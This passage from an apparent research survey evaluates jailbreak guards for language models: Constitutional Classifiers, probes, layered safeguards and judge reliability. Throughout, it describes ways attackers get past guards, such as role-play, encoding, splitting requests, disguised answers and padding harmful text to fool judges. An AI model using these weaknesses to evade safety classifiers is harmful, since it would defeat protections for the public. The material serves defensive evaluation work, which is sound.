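The chance of finishing a 50-step project is 0.95⁵⁰, or 7.7%, without safeguards and 0.77⁵⁰, or about 0.0002%, with them. This calculation assumes the attacker gets only one try at each step, but the team acknowledges that real attackers could ask follow-up questions and recover from mistakes. Willison's objection still applies to attackers who already know most of what they need.

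### A version with fewer false alarms

For a more practical version, the team added many more harmless categories and built the guards on a smaller model, Claude 3.5 Haiku. This version covered only chemical weapons. In an automated test with 10,000 attack prompts, 86% of attacks succeeded against Claude 3.5 Sonnet alone and 4.4% succeeded with the guards in place. Of the prompts, 5,681 had alterations that weren't in the training data.

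All of these attacks were fixed, so the 4.4% figure is weak evidence of how the guards would perform against someone who adapts to them. The team also chose the guards' thresholds to catch as many of its own jailbreak prompts as possible within set limits on false alarms. This may have made the result look slightly better than it should, though the team had only two thresholds to adjust.

In a sample of 5,000 real conversations, the guards raised refusals by 0.38 percentage points, or about 19 conversations. This increase was not statistically significant, according to Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), a company post with the same title as the paper. The guards also added an estimated 23.7% to the cost of running the model, based on Anthropic's prices for models of each size.

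False alarms were more common on topics close to the forbidden one. The target model refused 3.6% of users' harmless chemistry questions, and the guards blocked another 3.4%. The false alarm rate was 26% on a set of very difficult chemistry questions.

### What size, data and augmentation contributed

Sharma and colleagues also trained guards from models of five sizes in one family, using the same amount of data and the same settings. At a fixed false alarm rate, larger guards consistently caught more attacks. Larger input guards lost less accuracy on unfamiliar attacks. Among guards that caught the same share of attacks, the larger ones generally raised fewer false alarms on chemistry questions.

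This is better evidence for the benefit of size than comparisons between released guards, and it agrees with Wu and Wei's results for probes. But both studies used fixed attacks, and the benefit was much less consistent in FAR.AI's tests with adaptive ones. Anthropic hasn't disclosed the five models' parameter counts, so outsiders can't work out how much larger a guard must be for a given gain.

More training data also improved detection substantially, and altering the data in more ways generally helped. The alterations included translation and paraphrase as well as jailbreak styles, and the team didn't report their effects separately. The experiment therefore shows that varied training data makes a guard more robust, but not how much of the gain comes from the jailbreak-style examples.

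The larger Claude 3.5 Sonnet, without this training, was a weaker guard than the trained Haiku models. Constitutional Classifiers tested Sonnet with instructions alone, with instructions to reason before answering, and with instructions plus 32 worked examples. The Haiku guards stopped more attacks than all three versions, with fewer added refusals and at lower cost.

Guards also worked better when the team built them on a model that had not yet been trained as an assistant. Sharma and colleagues think assistant training gives a model a concept of harm that conflicts with the one in the constitution.

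Harmless training examples also mattered, as they did when Karne retrained Qwen3Guard. Including synthetic ones improved robustness by over 40%, probably because the team sets thresholds by the false alarm rate. A guard that recognises harmless chemistry can use a lower threshold without raising more false alarms, so it catches more attacks.

### The public demonstration

For a week in February 2025, Anthropic invited the public to try to make a guarded version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet answer eight questions about chemical weapons. The 339 participants spent about 3,700 hours on more than 300,000 chats. Nobody got answers to all eight questions in the first five days, but four participants did in the last two. Anthropic judged one of their methods to be a universal jailbreak and another to be borderline.

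The most successful strategies included role-play, disguised wording and encoding. Encoding succeeded even though the team had trained the input guard to block attempts to set up a code, so the training still left some weaknesses to kinds of attack it covered.

The demonstration was easier for attackers than real use in some ways. An automated judge told participants whether each answer was good enough, and Anthropic left the guards unchanged all week instead of fixing weaknesses as they appeared. But the top prize was only $20,000, and determined attackers could spend much longer than a week.

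### Reading the prompt and answer together

*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei et al., 2026) found that attackers could exploit the separation between the input and output guards. Some split a harmful request into harmless-looking pieces to get it past the input guard. Others had the target model disguise its answer so that the output guard, which didn't receive the prompt, wouldn't flag it.

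These methods can make the target model much less useful to the attacker. Claude Opus 4's score on a difficult science test fell from 74.2% to 32.3% under one such attack and to 49% under another. But the loss varied, and the team expects attackers to find methods that reduce the model's performance less.

The team therefore replaced the two guards with a single "exchange classifier", which reads the prompt together with the answer as the target model writes it. This classifier took about 50% more compute to run than the two guards, so the team looked for ways to reduce that.

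### A cheap first stage

In the two-stage version, a small guard reads everything and passes suspicious exchanges to a guard about three times its size. The small guard can flag far more traffic than a guard working alone, because a flag only leads to a second check. It sent about 10% of traffic to the larger guard.

The small guard still needs a low miss rate, because the larger guard checks only what the small one flags. The team set the small guard's threshold to flag the vast majority of attacks in Anthropic's internal collections. A weak guard can therefore be enough for the first stage if its threshold is low and a stronger guard filters out the false alarms.

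The two-stage version cost 5.4 times less to run than the exchange classifier. Some of this saving came from the team making its software more efficient. The updated larger guard was already three times cheaper to run than the earlier one.

### Using the target model's own activations

The team's final version replaced the small guard with a linear probe. The probe reads the target model's activations, which the model already computes to write its answer. At each token, it multiplies the activations from all the model's layers by learned weights, adds the results and turns the total into a score. For a model with 27 billion parameters, the team estimates the probe takes about 377,000 operations per token. A separate guard with 4 billion parameters would need about 8 billion, or about 20,000 times as many.

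A harmful answer can begin harmlessly. Ordinary training would teach the probe to score those opening words as harmful, because the whole answer is labeled "harmful". The team instead gave the most weight to the tokens with the highest harm scores. It also averaged scores over 16 tokens so that a single odd token wouldn't trigger a flag.

Cunningham and colleagues compared the probe with separate guards on about 7,000 exchanges from earlier human attacks, setting every guard to refuse 0.1% of ordinary conversations. About 1.4% of attacks got past the probe. It did better than the small first-stage guard and almost as well as the larger guard, built on Claude Haiku 4.5. However, it flagged more harmless scientific requests than the separate guards.

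Combining the probe with the larger guard worked better than using either alone or combining the small guard with the larger one. The probe's scores agreed less closely with the larger guard's than the small guard's did, which suggests that the probe and the larger guard miss different things.

The result also shows that parameter count is a poor measure of a guard's strength, because the probe has very few parameters of its own but uses what Claude Sonnet 4 has computed about the exchange.

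Anthropic's post *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* argues that a model's activations are much harder for attackers to manipulate than its final answer. The published tests don't establish this, because the 7,000 exchanges were fixed attacks and the human attackers faced the probe only in combination with another guard. Someone with access to the target model's internals could search directly for text that fools the probe, but Anthropic doesn't give users that access.

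### How the four versions compared

The team again paid people to attack each version and counted "high-risk vulnerabilities". These were attacks that got the model to answer at least six of eight questions, with at least half the detail that a model without safeguards would give.

| Version | Vulnerabilities found | Attempts | Traffic refused | Relative compute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output guards | 13 | 695,000 | 0.073% | 100 |
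| Exchange classifier | 2 | 226,000 | 0.038% | 150 |
| Two stages | 5 | 569,000 | 0.036% | 27.8 |
| Probe and larger guard | 1 | 198,000 | 0.050% | 3.5 |

The final version had the lowest rate, at 5 vulnerabilities per million attempts, compared with 19 for the separate guards. But these rates are based on very few successes. If the two versions were equally vulnerable, chance alone would produce a gap at least this large in the newer one's favour about 15% of the time. The target model, half of the questions and the prize rules also changed between campaigns.

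The savings in compute are much clearer. In the final version, the probe sent about 5.5% of traffic to the larger guard, and the system then combined the two scores with nearly equal weight. Anthropic estimates that this would add about 1% to the cost of running Claude Opus 4.

Anthropic also says refusals fell by 87%, from the 0.38% reported in 2025 to 0.05%. The new rate is only about a third lower than that of the separate guards in the table, and the exchange classifier and two-stage version had even lower rates.

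### What rests on Anthropic's word

Nearly all of these figures come from Anthropic, which chose the questions, ran the judge and withheld some details of the system for security. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) appeared at ICLR, whose peer reviewers could assess the methods but not rerun the tests on Anthropic's systems. Outsiders did carry out many of the attacks, and the public demonstration let them try to get past the guards.

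Cunningham and colleagues report that expert attackers outside the bounty programme found universal jailbreaks for the two-stage version, using automated tools and substantial effort. They also thank the UK and US governments' AI testing bodies and FAR.AI for attacking various versions, but don't give each group's results.

Balancing misses against false alarms remains hard with Anthropic's newer models. When the company released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, asking what protein is could switch the user to a weaker model, according to Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen*. The same question got a normal answer soon afterwards.

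The next month, *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails* (Poireault, 2026) reported that a new classifier blocked over 99% of attempts using the jailbreak technique that had prompted US export controls. That figure covers one known technique, so it doesn't show how the classifier would handle a new one.

Anthropic has since added a check that relies on the target model's general capability. In *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment*, Zhang, Xia and colleagues (2026) have Claude assess each conversation for harm right after it responds. On Fable 5, this check flagged 78% of the conversations that a stronger classifier had flagged, and 94% of the high-priority ones, with a false alarm rate of 1%. These figures measure agreement with another classifier, so they don't count harmful conversations that both missed.

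Zhang and colleagues say that self-assessment improves as Anthropic's models become more capable. But a jailbreak that fools the model while it answers might also affect its assessment. Business Today's *Anthropic explains how Claude flags conversations that may involve harmful activity* notes that the check only marks conversations for review and that separate guards still handle blocking. The check's false alarm rate is twenty times the share of traffic that the final version in the table refused, which would be far too high for automatic blocking.

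### Explicit rules instead of attack data

Kang and Li (2024), in *R²-Guard*, tried to make a guard robust without training it on attacks, by adding logical rules to existing classifiers. The classifiers estimate how likely a text is to fall into categories such as self-harm. The rules then connect the categories. For example, instructions for self-harm count as self-harm, and self-harm counts as unsafe.

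The guard gives each possible combination of true and false labels a weight based on the classifiers' estimates, then increases the weight for every rule the combination satisfies. The probability that the text is unsafe is the share of the total weight on combinations labelled unsafe.

Suppose the classifiers assign self-harm a probability of 0.6 and "unsafe" a probability of 0.5, and the only rule is that self-harm is unsafe. If satisfying the rule multiplies a combination's weight by 2.7, the probability of "unsafe" rises from 0.5 to about 0.62.

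Kang and Li tested the guard on harmful prompts containing automatically generated attacks of several kinds. It detected 98.7% of them on average, compared with 74.7% for a simpler combination of the same classifiers and 61.9% for Llama Guard. They credit the explicit rules for the difference. However, most of the attack text had been optimised against other models, and some of the rest against a smaller copy of the guard. Detection fell further when a language model rewrote the prompts in response to feedback, though some of the rewritten prompts may have been less harmful.

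The test contained only harmful prompts and used a fixed threshold of 0.5. With positive weights, rules of the form "this category is unsafe" can only raise the final score, so they would also push some harmless prompts over the threshold. On ordinary test sets that included harmless prompts, the rules did help the guard separate harmful prompts from harmless ones, but by much less than the attack results suggest. The guard averaged 0.869 on a measure that doesn't depend on the threshold, compared with 0.816 for the simpler combination.

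## Guards tested together with the model they protect

An operator who puts a guard around a target model wants to know how often attacks succeed against the two together. The guard's own miss rate doesn't measure this, because the target model refuses many attacks by itself, and a guard that blocks only those attacks adds no protection.

Wang and colleagues report both an attack success rate for the whole system and a passing rate for the guard. For an input guard, the passing rate is the share of attack prompts that get past it, regardless of how the target model responds. With Llama-3-8B-Instruct as the target model, 70.4% of attack prompts on average got past Llama Guard when it was used as an input guard. The attack success rate was 22.7%, compared with 23.7% without a guard.

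Llama Guard blocked nearly 30% of the attack prompts but lowered the success rate by only one percentage point. If it had blocked the same number at random, the success rate would have fallen from 23.7% to about 16.7% (0.704 × 23.7%). Most of the prompts it blocked must have been ones that would have failed against Llama-3 anyway. Retries may also have kept the success rate up, since some attacks could replace a blocked prompt with one that worked.

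On a fixed set of prompts, those two starting figures would have allowed any success rate from zero to 23.7%, because a guard that blocks 30% of prompts could block all of the 23.7% that work on the target model, or none of them.

Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026), in *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, give a clearer example because they scored every safeguard on the same 800 attack prompts. With Llama-2 as the target model, a probe on its activations blocked 514 prompts, yet attacks succeeded on almost exactly the same prompts as they did with no safeguard. A simple statistical filter blocked only 295, but many of those would have worked without the filter. The probe would look like the better protection if judged by block rate alone. Alotaibi and Ahmed recommend always running the same prompts against the unprotected model too, which exposes this error.

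### Input guards and output guards

Wang and colleagues classify guardrails partly by whether they act on the prompt, during the target model's processing, or on the finished answer. They compare the guardrails on security, added delay and memory use, and false alarms.

Wang and colleagues' passing rate means different things for input and output guards. An output guard is right to pass a refusal, so counting every exchange it passes would penalise correct decisions. In their results, each output guard's passing rate equals its attack success rate, which suggests that they count only harmful answers that get through. An output guard that did nothing would then have a passing rate of about 24% on Llama-3. That would look far better than the 70.4% for Llama Guard as an input guard, although the two would give nearly the same protection. Only the attack success rates allow a fair comparison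 between input and output guards.

When an output guard blocks a harmful answer, it stops an attack that has already worked on the target model, whereas an input guard often blocks prompts that would have failed. This advantage doesn't depend on the output guard's accuracy. But output guards are slower, and the operator pays to run the target model even for attacks that fail.

### The best safeguard depends on the attack

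Alotaibi and Ahmed tested seven safeguards, one of them an 8-billion-parameter guard model that checked both prompts and answers. Their main target model was Vicuna-7B, whose safety training is weak enough that many attacks succeed unless a safeguard stops them. They used 100 harmful requests and ran each attack three times.

Two of the three attacks were adaptive. One searched automatically for fluent prompts, and the other used a language model to rewrite each request. The third was a fixed suffix. The table shows attack success rates for the whole system and the share of 100 harmless prompts that either the safeguard or the target model refused.

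| Safeguard | Automated search | Rewriting | Fixed suffix | Harmless prompts refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 74% | 22% | 32% | 8% |
| Filter for improbable text | 72% | 24% | 0% | 8% |
| Probe on middle-layer activations | 73% | 21% | 29% | 26% |
| Instructions reminding the model to refuse | 75% | 7% | 13% | 39% |
| Voting over altered copies of the prompt | 65% | 19% | 5% | 20% |
| Guard model, 8B | 3% | 19% | 0% | 26% |

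The guard model was by far the best safeguard against the automated search. Against the rewriting attack, it lowered the success rate only from 22% to 19%, a difference that could easily be due to chance with 300 attempts in each condition. The rewriting attacker used a median of 24 candidate prompts per request, compared with 720 for the search. An operator who had tested only the search would have expected the guard to let through 3% of attacks.

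Simple instructions reminding the target model to refuse worked better than the guard against the rewriting attack (7%) but had no effect on the search attack. They also made the model refuse 39% of the harmless prompts. These prompts were written as counterparts to the harmful ones, so they cover sensitive subjects and would produce more false refusals than everyday traffic. Even so, the guard model raised the share that went unanswered from 8% to 26%.

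The filter for improbable text takes little compute to run. It stopped every prompt with the fixed suffix and refused no additional harmless prompts, but it blocked none of the fluent prompts that the search produced.

### A prompted model that did better than ShieldGemma

*STACK* (McKenzie, Hollinsworth and colleagues, 2026) compared guards in a complete open-source pipeline. It used the 14-billion-parameter Qwen3 as the target model and ran each guard once on the prompt and once on the answer. Every guard had to be smaller than the target model to keep delay and cost down.

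McKenzie and colleagues set the thresholds so that each pipeline refused 15% of harmless requests. This prevented any guard from looking more robust just by flagging more content. They acknowledge that 15% is too high for most products, so the test conditions were unusually favourable to the guards.

The harmful requests came from StrongREJECT, which covers subjects from illegal goods to disinformation, and from ClearHarm, a collection of requests that have no legitimate use and could lead to severe harm. Three fixed attacks altered the requests through random changes, rewriting or persuasive wording. Each attack made repeated attempts and succeeded if any of them produced a maximally harmful answer.

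Among the purpose-built guards, ShieldGemma did best against persuasive wording and about as well as the others against the remaining two attacks. But an ordinary Gemma 2 model with 9 billion parameters did better overall, and none of the three attacks succeeded against it on ClearHarm. McKenzie and colleagues gave it instructions and a few worked examples, with no further training. Google made ShieldGemma by fine-tuning the same Gemma model, so size and general capability can't explain the difference.

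Most of the purpose-built guards did worse on ClearHarm than on StrongREJECT, although ClearHarm's requests are more plainly harmful. The guards' training may have covered ClearHarm's subjects poorly. ShieldGemma's results on StrongREJECT may also have suffered because its policy doesn't mention disinformation. The pipeline's output guards saw only the answer, which may have hurt the performance of guards designed to read the prompt and answer together.

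McKenzie and colleagues show that specialised training can leave a guard worse than the model it started from, even at the same rate of false refusals. An operator can easily check for this by testing the original model with good instructions. The result doesn't show that prompting generally beats training. In Anthropic's tests, a large model given 32 worked examples stopped fewer attacks than smaller guards trained for the task.

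The prompted classifier's perfect score on ClearHarm also depended on using fixed attacks. An attack adapted to the pipeline succeeded on 71% of ClearHarm requests.

Other adaptive attacks have also narrowed the gaps between guards. In *PRP* (Mangaokar et al., 2024), one guard was best at stopping ordinary jailbreaks, but an adapted prefix attack bypassed it about as often as it bypassed the others. *Red-TTT* (Hu, Li et al., 2026) reports that an adapting attacker succeeded 59% to 63% of the time against each of three guards from different makers, compared with 77.5% with no guard.

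### How much a second guard adds

If a single guard offers limited protection, an operator might add another. The benefit depends on how often both guards miss the same items. For two guards that check the same item, Alotaibi and Ahmed give an exact formula:

both miss = p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂))

p₁ and p₂ are the guards' separate miss rates, and ρ is the correlation between their misses. If the misses are unrelated, ρ is 0 and the probability that both guards miss is p₁p₂. If two guards with equal miss rates always miss the same items, ρ is 1 and the second guard adds nothing.

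*Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer* (Yang, 2026) measured overlapping errors in checks on actions that AI agents propose, such as deleting a database. The question about overlapping errors is the same as for jailbreaks, although these are not jailbreak tests and nobody adapted the actions to evade the checks. Yang tested a set of 174 hand-written text patterns and four general-purpose language models on 560 actions that should have been blocked.

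Two of the language models each missed 10.5% of the harmful actions. Their misses overlapped on 5.2% of the actions, compared with the 1.1% expected if their errors were unrelated, a correlation of about 0.43. The hand-written patterns missed 13.4% and one of the models missed 10.5%, but their misses overlapped on only 1.3%, close to the 1.4% expected from unrelated errors.

Yang converts such results into a number of independent guards:

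equivalent guards = ln(share missed by all) / ln(g)

where g is the geometric mean of the separate miss rates. For the two language models, this gives ln(0.052) / ln(0.105), or about 1.3. The second model was worth roughly a third of an independent guard. The patterns and the language model together were worth about 2.1, so their combination lost nothing to shared errors.

A check's accuracy on its own was a poor guide to how many harmful actions it caught that other checks missed. Yang's strict count treats passing an action to a human reviewer as a miss. Extra patterns for cloud services lowered the pattern set's miss rate from 13.9% to 11.1%, but added no catches to any group of three language models, because the models already caught those actions. A crude list of 50 patterns missed 85.7% of harmful actions by itself, but caught a few that a group of three models had missed.

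These results support combining different methods, but only against attackers who don't know the rules. An attacker who knows them can write an action that matches none of the patterns. Even without an attacker, the patterns missed 52.9% of harmful actions in a collection from an unfamiliar area.

### Guards from different makers

People often buy guards from different companies so that their errors will be independent. Yang's four language models were one from OpenAI and three from Anthropic, and all six pairs had overlapping errors. A fifth model from another company showed the same pattern. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026), which reviews evidence from software checking, notes that companies train on overlapping public text and sometimes build on the same underlying models. It cites research in which combining models gave less than half the improvement that independent errors would have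 produced, and other research in which more capable models made more similar errors. If this also holds for guards, combining two highly capable guards might help less than their individual scores suggest.

An input guard is most useful if it catches the requests that the target model would wrongly answer, even if it misses others that the model would refuse. A guard built on a model from the same family as the target might share its weaknesses. The pipeline test by McKenzie and colleagues fits this idea, since the prompted Gemma guard did better than a prompted Qwen3 guard in front of a Qwen3 target model. However, the two guards also differ in other ways, so the result doesn't show that shared weaknesses caused the gap.

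Two safeguards with nothing in common can still make the same errors, because some harmful requests are easier to get answered than others. When Alotaibi and Ahmed allowed for this, the average correlation between safeguards other than the guard model fell from 0.585 to 0.171. Choosing guards with different designs can't remove the part of the overlap in errors that comes from the requests.

### Combinations attacked as a whole

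Alotaibi and Ahmed also attacked combinations of safeguards directly with the automated search. None of the four pairs they tested without the guard model did better than its stronger member alone. A group of six safeguards let through 57% of attacks, compared with 65% for its strongest member. Adding the guard model reduced the rate to 2%, but the guard alone let through only 3%, and the test was too small to show whether the other six contributed anything.

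The six safeguards also did worse together than their separate results suggested. In separate tests, 47% of requests had succeeded against every one of them, ten points below the success rate against the combination. Alotaibi and Ahmed attribute such gaps to interactions between safeguards. Chance could account for much of the difference, because the automated search doesn't succeed on exactly the same requests each time. Two runs against the unprotected model each succeeded about 74% of the time, with a correlation of 0.62. By Alotaibi and Ahmed's formula, both runs would succeed on only 67% of requests, even though neither run had a safeguard. Three of the four pairs had predicted rates of 65% to 67%, so their apparent extra protection was probably variation between runs.

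Combining guards can still work, as it did when Anthropic combined a probe with a larger guard. But Anthropic's comparison used fixed attacks, and Alotaibi and Ahmed tested only one guard model, so neither result shows how two different guard models would perform together against an attacker who adapts.

Adding safeguards also leads to more refusals of harmless requests. When the seven safeguards were tested one at a time with Vicuna, at least one led to a refusal on 60 of the 100 harmless prompts. All seven together refused 83, including 23 that were never refused in the separate tests. On another set of 400 harmless prompts, chosen because models tend to refuse them wrongly, the combination refused 398.

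Part of this came from safeguards that change the target model's instructions or prompt. Combining such safeguards can provoke refusals. Guards that only read and block don't have that effect. If two such guards each flag 1% of harmless prompts, together they flag between 1% and 2%, depending on how much their false alarms overlap. To keep the combined rate at 1%, the operator may have to raise both thresholds, and each guard will then miss more harmful content than it did alone.

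## How the choice of judge changes the measured success of an attack

Most published attack success rates depend on the verdicts of a judge model, which is often a guard model. Two judges can give very different rates for the same target model. *MultiBreak* (2026) used two guards as judges, the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3Guard and the 20-billion-parameter gpt-oss-safeguard, and the attack success rates they measured differed by about 30% on two of the target models.

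### Four ways to judge an answer

The method that needs the least computation searches an answer for refusal phrases, such as "I cannot", and counts the attack as successful if it finds none. It therefore also counts irrelevant or meaningless answers as successes. In *PandaGuard* (2025), phrase matching gave much higher success rates than three general-purpose models used as judges, for every kind of harm, attack and defence. Its agreement with those models, measured by Cohen's kappa, was only 0.07 to 0.13, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

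Another method is to score attacks with a fine-tuned classifier. Some researchers use a guard, such as Llama Guard or WildGuard, while HarmBench includes a classifier trained specifically for this purpose. Researchers can also prompt a general-purpose model, such as GPT-4o, to act as the judge, and the prompt may ask it to grade how detailed an answer is.

Human review is slow, but researchers use it to check the other three methods. Reviewers don't always agree with each other. In *GuidedBench* (2025), two experts gave the same label to 93.4% of 700 answers, and three general-purpose models agreed with the experts on 88.5% to 97.1%. In *Jailbreak Distillation* (2025), all three annotators agreed on 91 of 100 conversations, and a prompted judge matched the majority label on 98.

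### An audit of 500 answers

Judges can do much worse on the output of a particular attack than these high agreement rates suggest. In *Escaping Alignment* (Biroli, 2026), two judges scored the same 12 million answers from a small target model, Qwen2.5 (3B parameters). Granite Guardian 3.0 (2B) flagged 4.4% of the answers as harmful, while the HarmBench classifier (13B) flagged 0.3%.

Biroli then labelled 500 answers by hand in a blind audit, taken from a separate run of 4 million by the same model. An answer counted as harmful if it gave any of the requested content, even in degraded form. The percentages below exclude 37 answers Biroli was unsure about.

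| Granite | HarmBench | Answers in the run | Harmful, from the labelled sample |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | Flagged | 5,092 | 88% |
| Flagged | Passed | 169,052 | 12% |
| Passed | Flagged | 6,118 | 73% |
| Passed | Passed | 3,819,738 | 3% |

Overall, 14% of the answers that Granite flagged were harmful (95% interval 9% to 23%), compared with 79% for HarmBench (70% to 86%). But Granite caught 85% of the harmful answers that at least one judge flagged, compared with 30% for HarmBench.

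Only 14% of Granite's flags were correct because harmful answers were so rare. On the audit's figures, it flagged only about 4% of the harmless answers, but these false alarms still outnumbered its correct flags six to one. Agreement rates can hide this problem, since a judge that never flagged anything would have agreed with Biroli on about 96% of the answers.

The bottom row of the table has the largest effect on the estimate of the true success rate. Only 3 of the 96 labelled answers in that group were harmful, but the group is so large that 3% of it is about 119,000 answers, four times as many as the two judges caught between them. Including them puts the true rate at about 3.7%. This is far above HarmBench's 0.3% but close to Granite's 4.4%, because Granite's false alarms and misses nearly cancelled out. HarmBench, the more precise judge, therefore seems to have given the less accurate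 rate. Because the estimate for this group rests on only three harmful answers, the true rate could be anywhere from about 2% to 9%.

Biroli, the paper's only author, audited one small model and cut off its answers at 96 tokens. The percentages may be quite different in other experiments.

### Correcting a reported success rate

With a labelled sample from both groups, researchers can correct a judge's figure:

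true success rate = (flagged × share of flagged that are harmful + passed × share of passed that are harmful) / attempts

Suppose a judge flags 200 of 1,000 attempts as successful. If 79% of the flagged answers and 3% of the other 800 are harmful, there are 158 + 24 = 182 real successes, and the true rate is 18.2%, not the reported 20%. If only 14% of the flagged answers and the same 3% of the others are harmful, there are 28 + 24 = 52 real successes, and the true rate is 5.2%.

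These percentages depend on how common harmful answers are, so researchers can't reuse them for a real correction. For example, a judge might catch 80% of harmful answers and flag 5% of harmless ones. If half of all answers are harmful, 94% of its flags are correct, but if only 1% are harmful, 14% are correct. Researchers have to label a sample from the experiment whose rate they want to correct.

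*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) uses a simpler correction, which multiplies the reported rate by the share of flagged answers that are harmful. In the illustration above, this gives 15.8% and 2.8%, which leave out the 24 successes the judge missed. The paper labels only flagged answers on the grounds that nearly all the others are harmless and checking them would use up the budget. But Biroli's audit shows that when there are very many unflagged answers, the small share that are harmful can outnumber all the answers the judge flagged.

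The paper's 6,642 human labels cover answers that a judge from the StrongREJECT project had already flagged. By its counts, people found only 1,437 of them, or 22%, harmful. (The text gives 78%, which doesn't match the counts.) On a balanced selection of these answers, four other judges, including Llama Guard 3 and the HarmBench classifier, did only slightly better than chance on average. This result doesn't show how well judges do in general, because the selection left out the plain refusals that most judges get right and included many answers that the StrongREJECT judge had wrongly flagged.

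### Many attempts at the same request

False alarms add up when an attack makes many attempts and needs only one success. On the 20 requests that were hardest to get answered, Biroli estimates that Granite wrongly flagged about 1.4% of answers as harmful. If its errors were independent, 100 attempts at such a request would produce at least one false success 76% of the time, even if the target model never gave a harmful answer. For these 20 requests, Biroli checked 97 answers that only Granite had flagged, and two were harmful.

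Some attacks also use a judge's verdicts to select or improve their attempts. This can lead them towards harmless answers that the judge misclassifies as harmful. If the same judge does the final scoring, the attack will look more successful than it is. *A Coin Flip for Safety* reports that a popular attack based on repeated sampling gained disproportionately from judges' false alarms.

### Garbled answers

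Some attacks and defences make the target model produce gibberish, which should count as a failed attack. In *AnchorRep*, Wertheizer, Himelstein and colleagues (2026) tested judges on 200 harmful answers, 200 harmless ones and 100 garbled ones.

| Judge | Harmful answers caught | Harmless answers flagged | Garbled answers flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| WildGuard 7B | 68.5% | 2.5% | 71% |
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 55.5% | 2.5% | 15% |
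| HarmBench 7B | 68.5% | 11% | 13% |
| HarmBench 13B | 80% | 28% | 13% |

WildGuard rarely flagged readable harmless answers, but it labelled 71% of the garbled ones unsafe, even though the test favoured it in one respect: all the readable answers came from its own test set. Llama Guard was at a disadvantage because it was given the answers without the requests.

Wertheizer and colleagues then added automatic rules, including a gibberish detector, and used a judge only for doubtful cases. With WildGuard as the judge, overall accuracy rose from 72% to 84%. None of the garbled samples counted as successes, but the team had chosen those samples with the same detector. The rules also raised the share of harmless answers wrongly flagged from 2.5% to 13%.

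The detector did less well in the team's main experiment. For one defended version of Llama 3, the automatic process counted 58 successes, but 52 of them were gibberish. Manual review, which also looked for successes the process had missed, lowered the attack success rate from 2.9% to about 0.5%.

The results of manual review depend on what the reviewers count as harmful. Wertheizer and colleagues rejected fluent answers built around invented devices or procedures, because an attacker couldn't use them. *A Coin Flip for Safety* counts an answer as harmful if the model tries to comply, even if the instructions wouldn't work. Both rules are defensible, but they would give different success rates for the same answers. Almost all the answers that Wertheizer and colleagues rejected as invented came from their own defence, so it would be worth having someone else check those decisions.

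### Whether larger judges agree better with people

Evidence on whether larger judges agree better with human labels is limited and mixed. In *ATTCK-R* (2026), a 20-billion-parameter model from OpenAI reached an F1 of 86% against human labels on 279 conversations, compared with 62% for the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 and 66% for GPT-4o-mini, whose size OpenAI hasn't disclosed. These models differ in much more than size.

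The two HarmBench classifiers make a closer comparison, and the larger one has no clear advantage. It caught more harmful answers but also flagged more harmless ones, and both classifiers scored about 57 points on Youden's index across the 500 samples. Even these two differ in more than size, because one is built on Mistral and the other on Llama 2. Nobody seems to have published a proper test, which would train one judge at several sizes and compare each version with human labels on answers produced under attack.

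Capable general-purpose models can report similar overall rates of unsafe answers when used as judges. *Response-Based Knowledge Distillation for Multilingual Jailbreak Prevention Unwittingly Compromises Safety* (2026) had GPT-4o and Claude Haiku 4.5 judge about 3,150 answers. GPT-4o labeled 417 unsafe and Claude labeled 478, a gap of about two percentage points. On a separate set of 300 answers, GPT-4o labeled 150 unsafe and human reviewers labeled 136. But totals can be close even when judges disagree about individual answers. *ShallowDefend* (2026) compared several judges' verdicts answer by answer and found only moderate correlations.

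### Text that misleads a judge

In *Know Thy Judge*, Eiras, Zemour and colleagues (2025) tested whether four guards still recognised harmful answers after changes that left the harmful content in place. They rewrote the answers as stories in one test and surrounded them with harmless text in another. The table shows the share of 50 harmful answers that each guard missed.

| Judge | Original | Rewritten as a story | Surrounded by harmless text |
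|---|---|---|---|
| HarmBench 13B | 12% | 36% | 12% |
| ShieldGemma 9B | 50% | 70% | 90% |
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 4% | 2% | 28% |
| WildGuard 7B | 2% | 12% | 100% |

WildGuard missed fewer harmful answers than the other judges when the answers were in their original form, but it missed all of them when they were surrounded by harmless text. A researcher using it could therefore underestimate an attack that mixes harmful content with harmless text, and could overestimate one that produces gibberish.

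HarmBench, the largest of the four, was the only one that the surrounding text didn't affect. Eiras and colleagues attribute this robustness to its developers' testing, not to its size. But rewriting answers as stories tripled its miss rate, although human annotators gave the stories the same labels as the originals. When a much longer harmless passage was added after the answer, its miss rate was 94%.

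Eiras and colleagues edited the answers directly. A real attacker would have to make the target model write the extra text, which the researchers think is feasible but didn't test. The same manipulation would also threaten deployed output guards.

### One model as both filter and judge

If a guard filters a target model's answers and then judges the ones it let through, it will classify all of them as harmless, provided it uses the same threshold and receives the same text both times. Suppose 100 attacks each produce a harmful answer, and the guard misses 30 of them. As the judge, it misses the same 30 again, so the reported attack success rate is 0% when the true rate is 30%.

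A different judge will find some of the harmful answers that a guard misses, but not necessarily most of them. If Granite had filtered the 4 million answers in Biroli's audit, HarmBench would have flagged 6,118 of those that got through, and about 73% of those flags would have been correct. By the audit's rough estimate, around 119,000 other harmful answers would have passed both.

A judge related to one of the guards can also distort a comparison between them. If the judge shares training data or an underlying model with one guard, it is more likely to overlook that guard's misses. That guard will then look more robust than another guard with the same true miss rate. As with combined guards, choosing a judge from another company may not fully solve this.

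Counting an attack as successful only when two judges agree misses many real successes. In Biroli's audit, 88% of the answers that both judges flagged were harmful, but the harmful ones made up only 15% of all the harmful answers that at least one judge flagged. Reporting the attack success rate under each judge separately, as *ShallowDefend* does, shows how much the result depends on the choice of judge. To find harmful answers that every judge missed, someone has to read a random sample of the answers that no judge flagged.

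## Why a stronger guard is not always a more robust one

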